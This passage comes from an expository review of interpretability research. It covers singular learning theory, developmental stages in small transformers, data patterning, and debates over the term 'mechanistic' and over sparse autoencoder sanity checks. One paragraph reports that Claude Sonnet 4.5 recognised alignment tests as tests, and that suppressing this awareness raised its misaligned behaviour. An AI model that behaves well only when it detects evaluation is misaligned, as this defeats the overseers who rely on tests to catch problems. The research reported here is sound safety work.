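The estimate is less reliable for real networks. The definition assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, but researchers apply the estimator throughout training, when $w^*$ usually isn't one. The true value for a transformer is also generally unknown. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

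### Phase transitions in theory and in training

The LLC matters to SLT because it helps determine which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability of a region around a solution depends on its free energy, which for large $n$ is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Lower free energy means higher probability. Free energy has one term that penalises error and another that penalises complexity. The error term grows faster as data increases, so more data favours more accurate solutions even if they are more complex.

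Take a simple solution and a second one whose loss is 0.01 lower but whose LLC is 50 higher. The second becomes preferable once $0.01n$ exceeds $50 \log n$:

| Samples | Advantage from lower loss | Penalty for higher LLC | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 495 | Simpler |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Tie |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | More accurate |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. With these figures, the odds go from about 9,000 to 1 against the second solution to about 9,000 to 1 in its favour within 2,000 samples.

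Ordinary training is a different process, which follows one path through the space of weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and never compares all the settings at once. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that physicists don't speak of a phase transition in a single particle, which is the closest analogue of one training run. They still conjectured that most sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because the shape of the loss governs both processes.

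Critics pointed out that a loss curve can be S-shaped without any such transition. If the output depends on the product of two weights that both start near zero, each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the loss falls slowly, then fast, then slowly again near the minimum. In reply, Murfet distinguished a sudden change along the training path from a Bayesian transition that may lie behind it. Researchers can look for a Bayesian transition by estimating whether the later, lower-loss solution has the higher LLC. Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and others had done this in 2023 for a toy network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Murfet conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, though he was fairly confident that they exist.

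In a review of Hoogland and colleagues' post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that transitions should be at its centre. Kosoy argued that SLT might explain why networks generalise at all, with or without transitions, and that this matters more than the transitions do. Kosoy also said the agenda lacked a link between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, and an account of what is special about neural network architectures.

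John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the agenda understated the importance of transitions. A model changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to extrapolate, so the transitions are where safety problems could arrive without warning. That is a good reason to detect transitions, but it doesn't make them a good way to explain the rest of the network. Detection might also come too late. When asked whether researchers could see a transition coming, Murfet said the LLC seemed to show changes before the loss did, but he didn't know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

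### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the approach on two models. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated its LLC throughout training and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched:

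| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two heads attended more to the previous token, and the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to work together in the second stage, before any sign of this appeared in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

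Researchers can find the plateaus without knowing anything about circuits, which is an advantage over measures that require them to understand a mechanism before tracking it. But Hoogland and colleagues could identify what happened in each stage only because earlier circuit research had given them ways to score previous-token and induction heads. They also show only that the plateaus and these changes coincide in time, and they call for work to establish a causal link.

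The falls in the LLC are harder to reconcile with the theory, because in the worked example above the learner moves to a solution with a higher LLC. The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from example pairs in its input. Its LLC fell over a long period late in training, while many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero and it got worse at handling unusually large inputs. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

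### Measuring individual attention heads

A single LLC for a whole model cannot show which part is changing. Wang and colleagues refined the measure for the same language model. They froze all the weights except those of one attention head to get an LLC for that head alone. They also evaluated the loss on other data, such as computer code.

The curves for the 16 heads started out alike and then diverged. An automatic clustering of the curves grouped the heads by function, separating induction heads, for instance, from heads that memorise multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens with or without gaps. Among the second-layer heads, those with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. When the team removed each head's contribution in turn, the head with the higher LLC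 on code proved more important for patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

The method also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. In the third stage, the estimates began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads but kept rising for the second-layer ones. The second-layer estimates fell too in the last stage, but much less steeply. They guessed that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting more complex predictions in the second layer.

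They tested this on nested brackets, where a model must close a quotation mark before it closes the parenthesis around it. Disrupting only the path from the first-layer multigram heads to one bracket-matching head in the second layer increased the loss, starting at about the time they had predicted. For brackets without nesting, the same disruption had little effect by the end of training. They used the LLC to decide where to look, then confirmed the connection with a standard intervention from circuit research. Wang and colleagues hope that their approach may eventually replace detailed head-by-head analysis, but they still needed that analysis here.

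### Changing the training data

If training data shape a network's structure, researchers could also choose the data to produce the structure they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. Their tool is the susceptibility, which measures how much some property of the network's structure responds to a slight change in the data. With $d\mu$ for the change in structure, $dh$ for the change in data and $\chi$ for the matrix of susceptibilities,

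$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{+} d\mu.$$

The second equation inverts the first to give the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in structure. Here $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which is used in place of an inverse when a matrix has none.

Wang and Murfet tried this on the induction circuit, again in the 3-million-parameter model. They computed each token's susceptibilities for all 16 heads and found the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit. Then they retrained the model with those tokens' loss multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each weight. At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly, and the models at weight 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

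Anyone who knows what induction heads do might have expected this, since most of the selected tokens complete a repeated sequence. The achievement was using susceptibilities to identify these tokens. Zero weight also had side effects on how the model handled numbers and word endings.

A second experiment is a harder test of the theory. Models learned to classify sequences of parentheses as valid or invalid, but the training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting. When two solutions have equal loss, SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner favors the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other, and trained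 100 models on each version of the data. They then tested the models on the omitted sequences, where counting gives an accuracy near 0 and checking the nesting gives an accuracy near 1.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra examples meant to favour counting | 0.004 |
| Extra examples meant to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction under ordinary SGD, which is some evidence that Bayesian reasoning applies to real training. However, the extra examples behind the second shift were expected to raise the LLC of the counting solution. They instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet still describe the correspondence between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis.

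*Patterning* also reflects a change in how Timaeus presents its work. In a 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland described developmental interpretability to the podcast host Daniel Filan as one part of a wider agenda called "SLT for Alignment". Another part examines a single snapshot of a model and measures how the geometry around it depends on the data. By 2026 Wang and Murfet described circuits and sparse autoencoders as ways to study a model's state, and susceptibilities as a way to study its sensitivity to data. Phase transitions, the organising idea in 2023, have little role in that account. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues, who work outside the programme, still characterise it by its focus on a sequence of phase transitions. They trace it to the mechanistic interpretability community but consider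 its toolkit distinct.

### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

If the LLC and circuit analysis capture the same computation, a component that contributes more to that computation should be more tightly constrained. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, were the first to test this in a pretrained language model. They used all 154 released training checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow the heads in each layer.

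The task was to close nested brackets of several types. Pythia-1B learned it gradually and only in part, reaching 59.5% accuracy with four types, mostly because it often opened another bracket instead of closing one. Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit of 26 components using interventions alone. Some components encode each bracket, some track which brackets are open, and others identify the type needed next and turn it into a prediction. To check this account, the researchers removed the record of open brackets from the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size left it at about 60%.

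Only then did they measure the geometry. The usual LLC sampler turned out to move each weight in this model by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. They therefore kept their perturbations small enough to preserve the predictions and computed the curvature of the loss around each component's weights. From this they derived three measures:

- **The Fisher trace** adds up the curvature over all directions.
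- **The count of constrained directions** includes every direction whose curvature exceeds a low threshold. It is the closest of the three to the LLC.
- **The gain Fisher** measures the curvature when someone turns a component's whole output slightly up or down.

They compared changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating the component, which means setting its output to zero. The figures are median rank correlations after adjustment for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step:

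| Measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect across the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The main result is the correlation of 0.51, and the association was positive for 97% of components. But a component's Fisher trace followed the model-wide trend almost as well as it followed the component's own importance. The correlation was also nearly as high outside the circuit (0.49) as inside it (0.56). A researcher with only the Fisher traces could tell when components in general were becoming more important, but would struggle to identify the ones that close brackets.

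The gain Fisher is specific to each component, but its near-perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because turning an output down slightly is a small version of turning it down to zero. The small intervention predicts the large one well, which is useful to know but has little to do with the LLC.

The LLC tracked ablation effects reasonably well for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component, once formed, grows stronger along directions that the loss already constrains. This growth increases the effect of ablation but not the LLC, which measures how many constraints there are. They illustrate this with a model whose output has mean $s\theta$, with $\theta$ trained to 1. The LLC is 1/2 whatever the value of $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero has an effect of $s^2/2$, which is 0.5 when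 $s = 1$ and 50 when $s = 10$.

Another mismatch arises because the eight heads in the first layer can partly stand in for one another. Removing all of them together does far more damage than the individual removals would suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). Measuring the geometry one component at a time therefore misses this redundancy, just as ablating one component at a time does.

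The study also bears on whether SLT adds anything to ordinary curvature. Hoogland and colleagues had reported that standard curvature statistics missed the stage boundaries that the LLC revealed in their regression model. In Pythia-1B, as long as the predictions were preserved, the first correction beyond curvature was typically 0.032% of the count. Much of what the usual sampler adds may therefore come from weight settings at which the model already behaves differently. That information may still be useful, since the usual sampler's estimates correlated with how well the model encoded the distance to the last open bracket (0.46), while none of the local measures did.

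Ji and colleagues prove that both approaches depend on the same mathematical object, the map from a component's weights to the model's predictions. When the number of independent constraints stays constant near the trained weights, the LLC is exactly half that number. This explains why the two kinds of measurement can agree, but they aren't interchangeable, because only the interventions revealed that the model keeps a record of open brackets. The agreement also depends on the data. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between how the LLC estimates and ablation ranked components was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit.

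## Disputes over which work counts as mechanistic

Researchers now use "mechanistic interpretability" for circuits, steering vectors and learning coefficients alike, and they disagree about what the term requires. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe counted four senses, two technical and two cultural:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, explaining all or part of the way it gets from input to output
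- any research that describes a model's internals, meaning its weights or activations
- research by a particular community, whatever its methods
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

### The two technical senses

A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (causes) into others (effects). In a neural network, the variables between input and output are activations, so the causal sense of "mechanistic" requires evidence about what happens when activations change. This excludes tests of inputs and outputs alone, as well as purely descriptive findings, such as that a neuron tends to be active on French text.

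The internals sense has no such requirement. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the drift towards it may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first looking inside, and the usual definitions did not specify which methods were acceptable. The two senses give different verdicts on the kinds of result described so far:

| Result | Finds a causal mechanism? | Studies internals? |
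|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No. It scores parts of the input and describes no step in between. | No. The gradient passes through the network, but the result concerns only the input. |
| Linear probe | No. It shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. | Yes. It reads activations. |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Not by itself. It links a direction to the inputs that activate it. | Yes. It comes from activations. |
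| Steering vector | In part. It shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not how the model produces or uses it. | Yes. It changes activations. |
| Tested circuit | Yes. Interventions support an account of which components do what. | Yes. It consists of internal components. |
| LLC curve | No. It tracks how tightly the loss constrains the weights, without identifying a computation. | Yes. It describes the weights. |

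Several of these classifications depend on what researchers do with a tool's results. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can become mechanistic once someone uses its direction to intervene on the model. The causal sense of "mechanistic" therefore applies to experiments more than to tools.

Some researchers, including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller, have proposed a narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head explanation would not qualify, because it leaves out how the model detects that "ABABA" is a repeating two-letter pattern and how it turns the copied information into a prediction of "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this rule would exclude most early circuit work and that few researchers have adopted it. A partial explanation can still be correct and testable, so the rule concerns how complete an explanation is more than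 what kind it is.

### How the label came to mark a community

In computer vision, the word "mechanistic" distinguished work from the usual alternative, saliency maps. It distinguished much less in natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had studied the internals of language models since at least 2016. They trained probes, linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax, and often checked their findings by intervening. They started a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had an interpretability track.

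The circuits researchers who moved to language models in 2021 had little contact with the field of natural language processing (NLP). Many of their recruits came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and joined because they thought understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed.

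Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide shows how hard the boundary was to draw. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who used it to edit facts stored in a language model. But he classed the ROME paper itself as non-mechanistic. One could defend this by saying that patching is meant to help understand a model rather than change it, as editing does. That would make the researcher's purpose the criterion, which would also exclude much work on steering.

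When the newer community began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was repeating their work. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and others said particular results were not new. Belinkov's objection to *Representation Engineering* was one of these complaints. In 2024 Andreas wrote that mechanistic interpretability seemed to differ from other interpretability mainly in the authors' social networks.

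Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, and they sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, which makes a social boundary easier to find. They also give the newer community considerable credit. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders prompted much further research. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions of dollars in grants, and training programmes brought in new people.

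The money and interest gave NLP researchers a reason to adopt the label too, so it came to cover the whole field. Adoption may have been less complete than this implies, since the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academics have not broadly taken up the term.

### Philosophical definitions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to replace the social boundary with a technical one. They define the field by its explanations, which must meet four conditions.

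A *model-level* explanation is about the neural network itself, which turns text into probabilities for the next token. Explanations based on a chatbot's written reasoning or its use of tools don't qualify, because they are about the larger software system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this condition reflects how the field happened to develop.

An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to idealisations that only help people predict its behaviour. One cited example of a non-ontic explanation is work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues that appeals to a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits.

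A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows a continuous chain from cause to effect. To explain why a model continued "ABABA" with "B", for example, it has to trace the steps from the input to that output. It is not enough to say that "B" is common after "A" (a correlation), that the model's purpose is to predict text, or that models of its size generally get such patterns right (a general law).

A *falsifiable* explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong, like the account of the car detector in InceptionV1.

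Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the steps of an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. Matching outputs alone is too weak a test, since the two copying rules that continue "ABABA" with "B" would both pass it.

They require a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Read strictly, this requirement would again exclude induction heads. Elsewhere they say that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more detail than one who wants to steer it. The definition therefore allows partial explanations but doesn't specify how partial they can be.

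Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, set only two requirements for work to count as mechanistic. It must seek the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour and not rely on correlations between inputs and outputs alone. It must also aim mainly at scientific understanding for researchers and developers, rather than at explanations for end users. These requirements would exclude an explanation written for a customer of why a bank's model refused a loan, but would include older NLP and XAI work with these aims, regardless of who did it.

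Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or explain the firing itself through ion channels, and both descriptions are equally mechanistic. If they are right, Zou and colleagues' preference for representations over neurons does not by itself make their approach an alternative to mechanistic work.

The two definitions differ on whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. In 2026, Simon and colleagues observed that the community still had no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

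### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting.

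Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, which did not require finding a circuit, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team thought it possible but unlikely that the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the behaviour.

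The team said that its new approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name mattered little. It still defined mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. The Sonnet experiment did not meet that definition either, because it used the internals mainly for control.

By July 2026 the wider meaning was familiar enough that a forum post, *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, explained the old one to newcomers. According to the post, people now call the original goal of reverse engineering "ambitious mech interp", and use the plain term for any technique that looks at internals to understand, explain or predict behaviour. The post describes the change as reasonable but warns that it affects how older claims should be read. A researcher who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would expose a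 deceptive model may have meant that fully reverse-engineering the model would reveal any hidden plan, an assurance that a linear probe does not provide.

One commenter called it "perverse" to use the term "mechanistic" for probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another replied that people do use it this way, and pointed to the posters at that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

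The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, defines mechanistic work narrowly but covers a wider range of research. Under its definition, work must study a network's internals and make causal claims, but the survey also discusses probes, steering and the study of training at length. It lists developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations, alongside the pragmatic and ambitious ones. Barez and colleagues include a chapter on tracing behaviour back to training examples, though they say this work does not meet their criteria. They discuss causal abstraction, which matches a network's computation to a simpler causal model, only briefly, even though they consider it arguably mechanistic.

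Barez and colleagues justify this breadth by noting that descriptive methods often provide the targets for interventions, so a survey without them would omit the first step of many experiments. The DeepMind team adds that a narrow definition no longer fits what people in the field do. It considers sparse autoencoders too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering and regards them as a way to study representations rather than mechanisms.

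The argument against using "mechanistic" more widely is that the word still suggests a particular kind of evidence. If it covers both steering a behaviour and identifying the mechanism behind it, readers can easily mistake one for the other. Giving the old goal a new name helps only readers who know that the meaning of "mechanistic" has changed.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Sparse autoencoders show how far popular work under the label can be from its founding standard. They address the problem that one neuron may respond to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rebuilds each activation $x$ as

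$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions and the $z_j$ say how strongly each is active. (Most versions also add a constant.) In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero. Researchers then collect texts on which a feature is active and have a language model describe what the texts have in common. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

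This procedure does not test what the network does with a feature. In Olah's comparison of a neural network to a computer program, the procedure produces candidate variables but not the instructions that use them.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of features scored similarly on their descriptions and on how well they reconstructed the activations. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits a 2023 result from Trenton Bricken and colleagues in which description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

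One possible reason is that text is already sparse. Suppose each input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not which features are active, and an autoencoder can still find them. As a control, Heap and colleagues destroyed this structure by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the description scores fell to near chance.

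In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models mostly kept responding to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation. Given the difference between trained and random models, they do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

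Later work found a measure that separates trained models from those with random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable and 10% almost never reappeared. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although descriptions of the features could still score well.

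They also tested whether the stable features affect GPT-2's predictions by removing features from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into the model. Removing stable features harmed the predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. This is causal evidence that the stable features carry information the predictions depend on, but it does not show which computation any one of them takes part in.

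In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They either fixed parts of it at random values or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. These restricted versions scored about as well as fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

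The loosest restriction still allows some learning. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was originally at right angles to it. The stronger evidence comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

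The problem also occurs outside language. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) reports that the standard scores fail to separate trained from untrained versions of a transformer used in particle physics.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites studies in which two causal methods, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, also produced plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. One reason the paper gives for the results on random networks is that a network may contain several pathways that could each produce a behaviour on their own, so incompatible explanations can pass the same test. It recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and using more targeted interventions to choose between the remaining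 explanations.

An explanation of a random network can be correct, however, as long as it doesn't attribute the network's computation to training. Such a network still computes something, and Heap and colleagues suggest that their autoencoders may have described that simple computation correctly.
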